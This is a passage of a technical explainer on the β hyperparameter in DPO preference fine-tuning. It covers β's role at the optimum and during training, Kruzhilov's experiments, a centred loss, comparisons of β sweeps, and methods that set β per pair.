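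At the optimum, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because it makes the classifier steeper, and a steeper classifier reaches the right prediction after a smaller move. Confusion over the two temperatures has led some authors to describe β backwards. *SP²DPO* (2026) associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller ones with "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution", and *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as "higher alignment pressure". These descriptions can fit what happens early in training, because a larger β also multiplies the gradient, but they are wrong at the optimum.

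The limits of β also differ when DPO is treated as a classifier. As β goes to infinity, σ(βΔ) becomes a step function, so even the smallest positive margin Δ gives a confident prediction. At β = 0, the classifier predicts 50% whatever the policy does, so the loss is fixed at log 2 and there is nothing to optimise. RLHF with β = 0 still has a well-defined, if unwise, objective, which is to maximise the reward.

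### A ratio of two scales

The Bradley–Terry model as given so far has a hidden convention about how noisy the labels are. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes it explicit. Suppose that an annotator compares two responses with some random error, and let $s_a$ be the typical size of the error in units of reward. For a suitable distribution of errors, the probability of preferring the first response is

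$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{s_a}\right)$$

Precise annotators have a small $s_a$ and nearly always choose the better response. Careless ones have a large $s_a$ and choose almost at random. Now write λ for the coefficient of the KL penalty, to keep it apart from the β in the loss. At the optimum, the reward gap equals λΔ, and substituting this gives

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{\lambda}{s_a}\,\Delta\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{s_a}$$

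The usual derivation sets $s_a$ = 1, which makes β and the KL coefficient the same number.

Preference data can't separate λ from $s_a$, because only their ratio appears in the loss. A weak penalty with precise annotators (λ = 0.1, $s_a$ = 1) and a strong penalty with careless ones (λ = 1, $s_a$ = 10) both give β = 0.1, so they produce the same loss on every pair and the same trained policy. Even with unlimited labels, we would know only the exact share of people who prefer each response, and therefore the reward gap divided by $s_a$. An 80% majority could still reflect a small difference that annotators judge precisely or a large one that they judge badly. Telling these apart requires an outside way to fix the scale of the reward. Kruzhilov adds that trying different values of β doesn't provide one.

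The same β can impose different amounts of regularisation on two datasets, and a developer can't detect the difference from the data alone. Suppose that the true reward gap is 1 and the developer wants a KL coefficient of λ = 0.1, so the right margin is 10. With $s_a$ = 1, 73% of labels favour the better response, and β = 0.1 gives the right margin. With noisier annotators, for whom $s_a$ = 2, the share falls to 62%, and β would have to be 0.05 to give the same margin. If the developer leaves β at 0.1, the margin at the optimum is only 5. A KL coefficient of 0.2 would have produced that margin with the true reward, so the effective penalty has doubled.

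### Beta is not the sampling temperature

Language models have another setting called temperature, which developers choose when generating text. Sampling at temperature t raises each next-token probability to the power 1/t, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This calculation uses no reference model or reward.

If each response in the two-response example is a single token, the example shows how β differs from sampling temperature. At β = 1, the best policy gives the better response a probability of 0.40. Halving β raises this to 0.65. Halving the sampling temperature instead lowers it to 0.32, because a lower temperature favours the response that is already more likely, which here is the worse one. A very high β moves the probabilities back to the reference model's 0.2 and 0.8, while a very high sampling temperature moves them to 0.5 and 0.5.

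There is a way to change β at generation time, but it takes both models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that the best policies for different values of β are all geometric mixtures of the reference model and any one of the others:

$$\pi^*_{\beta/w}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{ref}(y|x)^{\,1-w}\;\pi^*_{\beta}(y|x)^{\,w}$$

A weight of w = 0 gives the reference model, which corresponds to an infinite β. A weight of 1 gives the trained policy, and a weight of 2 gives the policy for half the β used in training. Computing the exact mixture requires a sum over all possible responses, so Liu and colleagues approximate it by mixing the two models' next-token scores, as does *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025). This roughly doubles the computation needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues tested a mixture of open Zephyr-7B models with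 a question about how to make a fake credit card. The output contained instructions at w = 0 and a warning against the idea at w = 1. At w = 10 it still contained a warning but had begun to lose coherence.

Sampling temperature also works one token at a time, whereas β acts on whole responses. Slocum and colleagues note that a token-level temperature can change the ranking of responses from most to least likely, which a whole-response temperature would preserve. It can also make the text incoherent. When they asked a DPO-trained model for a two-sentence story about a doctor at a temperature of 1.4, one of the stories turned into garbled words and scraps of code.

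### Beta in PPO and in DPO

In PPO, β weights a penalty that the algorithm measures on the policy's own responses. If the policy drifts towards certain responses, it will eventually generate them and incur the penalty. Raising β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as the objective suggests. In experiments with online reinforcement learning, *ARMOR* (2026) finds that a larger β sharply reduces the measured KL(π || π_ref). The reverse divergence, KL(π_ref || π), which is large when the policy no longer gives responses that the reference model would give, falls much more slowly.

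DPO never measures a KL divergence, and β acts only through the logit βΔ on the pairs in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the resulting KL constraint as implicit and enforced only at the optimal solution, not during the training that leads to it.

Adding a third response to the example shows how much this matters. Let the reference probabilities be 0.18 for the better response, 0.72 for the worse one and 0.10 for another that appears in no preference pair. Compare two policies:

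| Policy | Better | Worse | Not in the data | Margin Δ | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.77 |

Both policies have the same odds between the two labelled responses, so they have the same margin and the same DPO loss at every value of β. PPO at β = 1 would subtract an average of 1.77 units of reward from the second policy and only 0.09 from the first. The first policy would have a lower DPO loss only if the dataset had pairs that include the third response.

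## What does beta do during training?

At the exact optimum, a smaller β gives a larger margin and a policy further from the reference model. This need not hold in training, because real runs stop short of the optimum after a limited number of steps, and β also affects the size of those steps. When Kruzhilov trained the same model with 14 values of β, the smallest value left it close to the reference model, and a value five times as large moved it furthest. Most practical advice still applies the rule for the optimum to training. *GAW-PO* (2026) says that smaller values of β "permit larger deviations from the reference model", and *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) associates lower values with aggressive updates.

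### Beta as a learning rate

The DPO gradient contains β twice, as a multiplier and inside the weight σ(−βΔ). Differentiating the loss on one pair, −log σ(βΔ), with respect to the margin gives the same two factors:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

At the start of training Δ is 0, so this slope is −β/2 for every pair. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, moves the parameters by the gradient times a learning rate. Under SGD, halving β therefore has the same effect at the start of training as halving the learning rate.

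Later in training, the weight fades faster when β is large. The table gives the size of the slope, βσ(−βΔ), at three margins:

| β | Δ = 0 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0048 | 0.0038 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0033 | $7\times10^{-12}$ |

At β = 0.5, a pair produces a strong update at first but almost none once its margin reaches 50. At β = 0.01, the update starts 50 times weaker but shrinks only slightly over the same range. Zhao describes the same trade-off, in which a small β keeps updates active over a wider range of examples, while a large β makes them sharper but more sensitive to noisy labels.

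A small β slows training in two ways, which matters when the run is limited in length. The margin needed to produce a given prediction is proportional to 1/β, so at β = 0.001 the policy needs a margin ten times as large as at β = 0.01. Its updates are also a tenth of the size. If a parameter change of a given size always moves the margin by the same amount, the policy needs about 100 times as many steps, and in general the number of steps grows as 1/β².

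### Kruzhilov's experiment

Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open chat model with 4 billion parameters, using about 36,000 human preference pairs from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset. He used SGD with the same learning rate in every run and trained for six epochs (passes through the data). To save computation, he used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, here 33 million.

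The main comparison used four values of β, with five random seeds for each. At the first logged step, the average gradient size divided by β was constant to within about 2% across a 20-fold range of β, as expected from the slope of −β/2.

Lowering β usually moves the trained policy further from the reference model, but here that held only from β = 0.01 to 0.002, where the final KL divergence rose from 0.54 to 0.83 nats per token. It then fell to 0.35 at β = 0.001 and 0.04 at β = 0.0005, leaving the policy very close to the reference model. At 0.54 nats, the tokens that the trained policy generates are typically 1.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and at 0.83 nats they are 2.3 times as likely.

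### The stopping model

Kruzhilov explains this rise and fall with a model that has one parameter, a tolerance τ. Training on a pair effectively stops once the slope falls below τ, because the remaining updates are too small to matter. The tolerance stands for several things at once: random noise in the updates, a learning rate that decays over the run, and the limited number of steps. Setting the slope equal to τ gives

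$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; 1 + e^{\beta\Delta} = \frac{\beta}{\tau} \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

The slope is steepest at the start of training, when it equals β/2. If β is 2τ or less, the slope is at or below the tolerance τ from the first step, and the policy never starts to change. Kruzhilov calls this range of β the dead zone.

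Above 2τ, the final margin rises with β, peaks and then declines. To find the peak, set the derivative with respect to β to zero and write v for β/τ − 1. This gives

$$\log v = 1 + \frac{1}{v}$$

which has the single solution v ≈ 3.59, so the peak is at β ≈ 4.6τ. The margin there is about 0.28/τ. Well beyond the peak, the margin falls roughly as log(β/τ)/β, and the usual rule applies again.

Kruzhilov then ran a finer sweep with the same set-up and one to five seeds per value. The table shows part of it. The last column is the model's prediction for τ = 0.00064, the value that best fits the sweep.

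| β | KL per token | Mean margin Δ | Margin in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.0015 | 0.61 | 73 | 202 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 429 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 385 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 269 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 | 171 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 | 29 |

The model predicts roughly the right shape, a steep rise and a slow decline, but overstates the height by a factor of two to four. Kruzhilov attributes this to the model describing a single pair, while the measured curve averages 1,920 validation pairs whose margins vary widely. At β = 0.0025, for example, the median margin was 87, while one pair in twenty had a margin above about 700. He therefore fits the height separately. He also estimated τ from the same sweep, so neither the height nor the location of the peak is independent evidence for the model.

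The dead zone fits the results worst. With this τ, it should cover every β up to about 0.0013, yet at β = 0.001 the policy reached a KL of 0.35 per token. Even at β = 0.0005, the policy moved further than at β = 0.2 by both measures. Kruzhilov acknowledges that the dead zone isn't absolute and suggests random updates as one reason. But the mean margin at β = 0.001 was nearly identical across four seeds (28.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3), which looks more like slow learning than noise.

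As β increases, the margin reached in a fixed number of steps rises and then falls, whatever the details of the model. A tiny β moves the policy too slowly to get far, and a large β stops producing updates while the margin is still small, so the largest margin has to be in between.

The β at the peak depends on the learning rate. In the model, halving the learning rate doubles τ if the noise stays the same, and so doubles the β at the peak. The value of about 0.003 on HelpSteer3 therefore has no general significance. When Kruzhilov trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Anthropic's dialogue data at five times the learning rate, the run with β = 0.001 ended up ranking validation pairs better than the run with β = 0.01. This agrees with the prediction, although the model and data also differed.

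### What changes under AdamW

Few people fine-tune language models with plain SGD. The default optimiser in Hugging Face's DPO software is AdamW, which divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. If β multiplies every gradient, it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Write m for the average gradient and v for the average squared gradient, both computed without the factor β, and η for the learning rate. Apart from a separate term for weight decay, the step is then

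$$-\eta\,\frac{\beta m}{\beta\sqrt{v} + \epsilon} = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon/\beta}$$

The constant ε, $10^{-8}$ by default, prevents division by zero. β cancels out of the step size unless it is so small that ε/β becomes comparable to √v.

Kruzhilov used his training logs to estimate the β at which this effect halves the step. At the start of training, it was about $7\times10^{-7}$ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged pairs, and about $10^{-5}$ for Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, on Anthropic's dialogue data. Both thresholds fell sharply later in training as the gradients grew. Ordinary values of β, between 0.01 and 0.2, are higher than these thresholds by a factor of roughly a thousand or more. Gradient clipping or a larger ε would raise the thresholds.

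His AdamW experiments agree with these estimates. On UltraFeedback, runs with β of one millionth or less stayed near the reference model for six epochs, with the loss near log 2, while a run with β = 0.001 clearly learned. Nobody would choose a β that small in practice, though, and these runs don't test whether the standard loss has a peak in the ordinary range under AdamW, though the algebra suggests that it mostly doesn't. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, which also divides by the recent size of the gradients, so the same cancellation applies to the original DPO experiments.

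The usual rule is therefore a better guide to ordinary DPO than the HelpSteer3 sweep might suggest. Even under SGD, it held from β = 0.003 upwards. Kruzhilov's models all had 4 billion parameters or fewer and used LoRA, so it is unknown how far the results carry over to larger models or to full fine-tuning.

### Why losses at different betas aren't comparable

A second problem remains with any optimiser. The DPO loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product, so policies that have changed by different amounts can have the same loss. For example, a margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.31, but the first policy has changed the odds between the two responses by a factor of $e^{100}$ and the second by $e^{50}$.

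A lower loss can even accompany a smaller change in the policy. In the sweep, the mean margin was 152 at β = 0.0025 and 15 at β = 0.2. A pair with the first margin has a loss of 0.52, not far below the starting value of 0.69, while a pair with the second has a loss of 0.05. Someone who chose β by comparing these losses would pick the policy that had separated the responses about a tenth as much.

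Kruzhilov shows how much this can hide. He trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with SGD, once with β = 0.01 and once with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate, so that the first updates were the same size. After six epochs, averaged over four seeds, the results were:

| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 48.6% | 62.4% |

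AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The two policies had indistinguishable validation losses, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference model and scored 14 points lower.

The losses converge because the two runs slow down at about the same value of βΔ. The run with the larger β reaches that value first, at a smaller margin Δ, and the other run reaches it later. In a similar comparison on HelpSteer3, with one seed, the losses agreed to within 0.003 while the KL divergences differed tenfold. On Anthropic's dialogue data, however, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03 and the training losses never matched.

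Comparing quantities that don't include the training β, such as Δ itself or the KL divergence, avoids this problem. Kruzhilov also computes the classifier loss on validation pairs without the reference model and with β set to 1, whatever β the run used.

### The centred-softplus loss

Kruzhilov also proposes a change to the loss that separates β from the step size. It subtracts the starting value, log 2, and divides by β:

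$$\mathcal{L}_{c}(\Delta;\beta) = \frac{-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \log 2}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}$$

The name comes from softplus, the function log(1 + eˣ), which the subtraction shifts so that the loss is zero when Δ is zero. For any fixed positive β, subtracting a constant and dividing by β doesn't change which policy minimises the loss. The slope becomes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{c}}{\partial \Delta} = -\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

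It starts at −1/2 for every β, and β now controls only how quickly the updates fade as the margin grows. In the stopping model, training on a pair ends at

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$$

This always increases as β falls, so the usual rule holds throughout, with no dead zone or peak. The loss can also be used to distinguish runs that the standard loss can't. In a single-seed version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final training loss was −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02.

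The new loss still works as β approaches zero, unlike the standard loss. For small β, the logarithm of (1 + e^(−βΔ))/2 is approximately −βΔ/2, and dividing by β leaves

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\mathcal{L}_{c}(\Delta;\beta) = -\frac{\Delta}{2}$$

Minimising this loss increases the margin at a constant rate, however large it already is. The gradient is the unweighted difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Up to a constant factor, this is the unlikelihood baseline that failed at summarisation in the original DPO experiments. Kruzhilov found training less stable at β = 0 than at any positive β, and presents β = 0 as a limiting case rather than a recommended setting.

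In his AdamW runs with the new loss on HelpSteer3, the policy learned most aggressively at β = 0 and 0.002 and least aggressively at 0.015, as the usual rule predicts. The order was reversed for the standard loss on the validation pairs, which was lowest at β = 0.015 and exactly log 2 at β = 0.

The centred loss does not in itself make DPO perform better. Under SGD, it produces the same updates as standard DPO with the learning rate divided by β, so a developer who retunes the learning rate for each β already gets much of the benefit. Kruzhilov matched the learning rates in this way on HelpSteer3 and compared the two losses over eight seeds. The length-controlled win rates were 54.7% for standard DPO and 55.5% for the centred loss, a difference well within the noise. The centred loss is more convenient because developers can change β without also changing the learning rate, and the loss values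 reflect how far the margins have moved.

### Why descriptions of beta conflict

The gradient also explains why authors disagree about the direction of β's effect. At a given positive margin, the slope βσ(−βΔ) increases with β until βΔ reaches about 1.28, where the predicted preference is 78%, and then decreases. A larger β therefore strengthens updates on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly or has only begun to learn, and weakens updates on pairs it has learned well.

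He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, associate a smaller β with tighter anchoring to the reference model. This is right if training ends before the run with the smaller β, which is slower, can catch up, as happened at the lowest values in Kruzhilov's SGD sweep. But they use values between 0.03 and 0.3, and in that range of the sweep, a smaller β moved the policy further from the reference model. *The Viscosity of Logic* also associates a smaller β with tighter anchoring and attributes this reading to "common derivations and implementations", but the standard derivation gives the opposite result.

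Software documentation mixes the two descriptions. Hugging Face's page says both that β controls "the strength of the preference signal" and that a higher β means less deviation from the reference model. Thinking Machines' guide, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, says that β "controls preference strength (higher = more conservative)". Both pages make sense if "strength" refers to the gradient early in training and "conservative" to the final model. EasyDeL's *dpo config*, the documentation for another training library, is riskier to follow because it says only that higher values make training "focus more on preference matching". After reading this, a developer who wanted the model to stay closer to the reference might reasonably lower β, which at ordinary settings would usually move the model further away.

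## How should beta be chosen, and should it differ between preference pairs?

Most developers start from β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. In five sweeps from 2025 and 2026, 0.1 was never the best value. The best values ranged from 0.001 to 5. In four of the five sweeps, the best value was the largest or smallest tested, so the optimum may lie outside the range those sweeps covered.

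### What the sweeps found

The five sweeps used very different training data. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, paired a stronger model's correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. *GAW-PO* used a general preference dataset. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, used arithmetic problems that a small model already solved every time. They had the model judge which of its own correct solutions was better, and tested it on harder problems.

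*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) ran DPO online. The policy generated new pairs of stories throughout training, a judge model labelled them, and a larger "gold" judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained on a small sample of UltraFeedback and counted confident factual errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 95%.

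| Sweep | Model and pairs | Learning rate | β tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, 53,000 pairs | Best of four for each β | 0.001, 0.01 | Peak accuracy on MATH-500: 82.3%, 81.2% |
| *GAW-PO* | Olmo 3 7B, 209,000 pairs | $10^{-5}$ | 0.002 to 0.2 | Average of 11 benchmarks: best near 0.02, almost total collapse at 0.002 |
| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, new pairs throughout | $10^{-6}$ | 0.002 to 0.1 | Peak gold Elo: 1122 at 0.002, 357 at 0.1 |
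| Hiss and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B base model, self-judged pairs | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.1 to 5 | Accuracy: 5.1% at 0.1, 13.6% at 5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct, 3,000 pairs | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | Confident errors: 1,701, 1,630, 1,595 |

### Why the best values disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the learning rate. Under AdamW, a small β does not make the steps small, so little slows the policy down when the learning rate is high. Xu and colleagues saw this at β = 0.001, where accuracy rose to 80.9% and then collapsed with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. With a fifth of that learning rate, accuracy peaked at 82.3%, the best result in their sweep.

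The collapse in *GAW-PO* may have the same cause. Every run in that sweep used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, five times the rate of the DPO baseline in the paper's main comparison. Standard DPO fails at β = 0.002 with that learning rate, but might not with a lower one. The form of the loss matters too. *GAW-PO* reports a control run at β = 0.002 that multiplied the log-ratio of every rejected token by 0.489, roughly halving the penalty on rejected responses. That run averaged 45.7 across the benchmarks, higher than the 41.0 of the main DPO baseline at β = 0.1.

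Correcting for the learning rate is difficult. Xu and colleagues first tried to equalise the initial steps by making the learning rate inversely proportional to β, from $10^{-6}$ at β = 0.001 down to $10^{-8}$ at β = 0.1. Accuracy peaked at 80.9% for β = 0.001, 80.3% for 0.01 and 78.3% for 0.1. This correction is right for plain SGD, but they used AdamW, which should have made the steps at β = 0.1 about a hundredth as large as those at β = 0.001. They report initial updates of similar size, which seems inconsistent with AdamW unless their measure leaves out the optimiser's rescaling of gradients. The low peak at β = 0.1 may therefore reflect only slow training.

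Their second comparison, the one in the table, is fairer. They tried the same four learning rates at β = 0.001 and β = 0.01, and the best was $2\times10^{-7}$ both times, as one would expect if β cancels out of the step size. The smaller β still scored 1.1 points higher. That lead is weak evidence, because they chose the best learning rates by testing on MATH-500 itself, with four samples per problem. When they retested the winning configuration with 16 samples and different software, it scored 81.3%.

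A high β works better when preference labels are unreliable. DPO at β = 0.1 halved the accuracy of Hiss and colleagues' model, which was 10.6% before any training. Even β = 5 did worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same problems, which reached 14.6%. The model's rankings of its own solutions had an average correlation of only 0.15 with those of a much larger model, so many labels were probably close to arbitrary. At β = 5, a predicted preference of 95% requires a margin of only 0.6 nats, compared with 29 nats at β = 0.1. A high β therefore limits how far the policy moves to fit unreliable labels.

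This seems to conflict with Kruzhilov's ratio β = λ/$s_a$, which requires a smaller β for noisier annotators if the KL coefficient is to stay the same. But that calculation assumes we know the exact share of people who prefer each response. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, and the loss treats each label as if everyone agreed with it. If the label is wrong, training keeps widening the margin in the wrong direction until the updates fade, which happens sooner when β is high.

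A better judge is a more direct remedy. In a separate experiment by Hiss and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO raised the model's accuracy from 67.8% to 69.3% with its own judgements and to 75.5% with those of a 30-billion-parameter model.

Online training favours a low β. In the sweep by Raychev and colleagues, β = 0.002 scored 765 Elo points above β = 0.1, which on the usual Elo scale would mean winning about 99% of comparisons. A low β is less risky here than with fixed data because the policy keeps generating new pairs, so the judge can penalise bad responses as they appear. A lower β didn't always score higher, since 0.02 slightly beat 0.01. The run at β = 0.1 also reached its highest rating at the final step, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

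The choice of β also depends on the metric. A judge's rating tends to rise as the policy moves towards the judge's preferences, and the gold judge doesn't penalise repetition across stories. In one of the study's main runs, at β = 0.02, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint had the same opening line. By contrast, the starting model already has some factual accuracy and well-calibrated confidence, which training can damage. Huang and colleagues found that a higher β was safer for these, but the effect was small. The starting model made 1,615 confident errors on 22,267 questions, and the three values of β changed this by −20, +15 and +86. Training length had a much larger effect. At β = 0.1, eight passes through the data raised the count to 2,409.

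### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

Betas between 2 and 10 usually belong to a different loss. Standard DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response. Length-normalised DPO takes their average, where |y| is the number of tokens:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

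If both responses have 500 tokens, β = 5 in this loss is the same as β = 0.01 in standard DPO. When the lengths differ, no single β in standard DPO is equivalent. For a preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 400, β = 5 multiplies the preferred response's log-ratio by 0.05 and the rejected response's by 0.0125.

SimPO, another variant, also averages over tokens but has no reference model. Its loss on one pair is

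$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses. With the constant γ, SimPO's predicted preference passes 50% only once $a_w$ exceeds $a_l$ by γ/β. Xu and colleagues tried β = 2 with γ = 1 and β = 10 with γ = 5, so the required margin was 0.5 nats per token both times. The run with β = 10 collapsed later but peaked slightly lower, much like DPO with a higher β, although the learning rates also differed. SimPO has no reference model, so its β can't be the coefficient of a KL penalty. Dividing β by the response length gives only a rough idea of how steep the classifier is.

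The β scales of standard and length-normalised DPO are easy to mix up. Hiss and colleagues say that their need for a high β agrees with earlier work, including the recipe for the open Tülu 3 models. But that recipe used β = 5 with length-normalised DPO, while Hiss and colleagues list the standard loss in their settings. For responses of a few hundred tokens, the same β is effectively a few hundred times larger under the standard loss.

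### Should each pair have its own beta?

Because β = λ/$s_a$, β should vary between pairs when some labels are more reliable than others. Each pair then has its own noise level $s_i$, and the right value for that pair is $\beta_i = \lambda/s_i$, which is larger when the label is more reliable. A large difference in quality between the two responses is no reason to change β, because under the Bradley–Terry model a larger reward gap already leads to a larger margin.

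Setting β separately for each pair also changes the pairs' relative influence on training, because AdamW cancels a factor that multiplies every gradient but not one that differs between pairs. At the start of training, the factor multiplying the gradient is ten times as large for a pair with β = 0.3 as for a pair with β = 0.03. Once both margins pass about 10 nats, the pair with the smaller β has the larger factor. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *SP2DPO* that no fixed set of weights on the pairs can reproduce this effect, since a weight changes the strength of an update but not the margin at which the update fades.

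Their own method sets β from the meaning of each pair before training starts. A language model reads the two responses and gives two scores between 0 and 1: the size m of the difference between them, and its confidence c that the difference is real and the label justified. Then

$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27\, m_i c_i$$

A pair with a large, clear difference (m = 0.8, c = 0.9) gets β = 0.22, and a pair with a small, debatable one (m = 0.3, c = 0.5) gets β = 0.07. In the default version, three annotator models each score every pair with three prompts, which makes about 540,000 annotations for the 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback.

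Setting beta from the confidence score fits the theory, but setting it from the size of the difference doesn't. To predict a 95% preference, the first pair in the example needs a margin of only 13 nats and the second needs 42, so the more important pair requires the smaller change. The method is meant to produce stronger updates on important pairs, but it does so only while the margins are small.

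He and colleagues compared the method with the best fixed β out of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Model | Before DPO | Random β per pair | Best fixed β | Default method | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.81 | 6.02 | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.96 | 39.35 | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.65 | 32.02 | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 |
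| Mistral 7B | 13.68 | – | 32.57 | – | 31.23 |

The default method beat random values by 0.8 to 2.2 points, so the annotations may carry useful information. But it lost to a fixed β on all three models with reported results. The best version beat a fixed β on two of four models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points. The researchers chose that version for each model from a larger set of annotators and prompts, using the same benchmark scores they report, so its lead is probably inflated. They also used the same learning rate for every run and tried no fixed β below 0.1, although their own method goes down to 0.03. A fixed β might have done better with a more thorough search.

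Other methods adjust β during training, using the policy's own log-probabilities. β-DPO, from Wu and colleagues, sets one value per batch. Let $M_i$ be the implicit reward gap of pair i, computed with a base value $\beta_0$, and let $M_0$ be a running average of these gaps. Then

$$\beta_{batch} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar M_{batch} - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

With $\beta_0$ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and $M_0$ = 1, a batch with an average gap of 2 gets β = 0.15, and a batch with an average gap of 0 gets 0.05. At an average gap of −1, β is zero. Below that, β is negative and training rewards the policy for preferring the wrong response. β-DPO also filters the data, favouring pairs whose gap is close to $M_0$ and dropping outliers, which might be mislabelled or too easy to teach the policy anything.

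The aim is to learn more from batches with small gaps. A smaller β leads to larger margins at the optimum, but it weakens the immediate update on a pair whose margin is still near zero.

ε-DPO, from Lee and colleagues, makes the decision separately for each pair. It estimates how the policy would look with a slightly different β by mixing the next-token scores of the policy and the reference model. Write z(β) for the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the estimated policy. The rule is

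$$\beta_i = \begin{cases}\beta/(1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } z \text{ rises steadily as } \beta \text{ falls}\\ \beta/(1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } z \text{ falls steadily as } \beta \text{ falls}\\ \beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Both models have already processed the pair to compute the loss, so the check needs no further passes through either model.

If ε-DPO mixed the probabilities of whole responses, the estimate used in this check, with weight w on the policy, would be $z = z_{ref} + w\Delta$, where $z_{ref}$ is the same difference under the reference model. Lowering β means raising w, so z would rise exactly when the margin Δ is positive. ε-DPO would therefore lower β on every pair whose margin was already positive and raise it on the rest. It actually mixes token by token, which adds a correction at each position, so the result of the check can differ, but the tendency should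 be similar.

Margin-adaptive DPO, which Rho proposed in 2025, leaves β alone. It trains a separate reward model first and multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight w(h) that depends on the reward model's gap h:

$$-\,w(h)\,\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

The weight is larger for hard pairs, where the gap is small, and smaller for easy ones. This gives up part of DPO's appeal.

These methods differ in which pairs get a larger β. β-DPO raises it when the policy already separates the responses well, while ε-DPO mostly lowers it then. SP²DPO doesn't use the policy and raises β when an outside judge sees a clear difference. They can't all be right about the direction, yet Wu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both report gains over standard DPO. One explanation is that any such scheme changes the average β and the effective learning rate, and that these changes produce part of the gain. Ruling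 this out would require an experiment that tunes β and the learning rate together for the fixed baseline and includes a run with the same values of β assigned to pairs at random. He and colleagues did include a run with random values, but they drew these evenly from the range 0.03 to 0.3 instead of shuffling the values their method had assigned. The average β may therefore have differed between the two runs, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

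Capping the margin is an alternative to varying β. Huang and colleagues replace βΔ in the loss with

$$\min\left(\beta\Delta,\; M_0\, e^{-\gamma H/\log|V|}\right)$$

H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction for the first token of the answer, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and $M_0$ and γ are constants. The cap is lower when the reference model is less certain. Once βΔ reaches the cap, the pair stops contributing to the gradient. After one pass through the data, the capped version made between 1,591 and 1,599 confident errors at all three values of β. Standard DPO made 1,595 at β = 0.2, so a good fixed β did as well. After eight passes at β = 0.1, the capped version made 1,559 errors and standard DPO made 2,409, which suggests that the cap mainly protects against training for too long.

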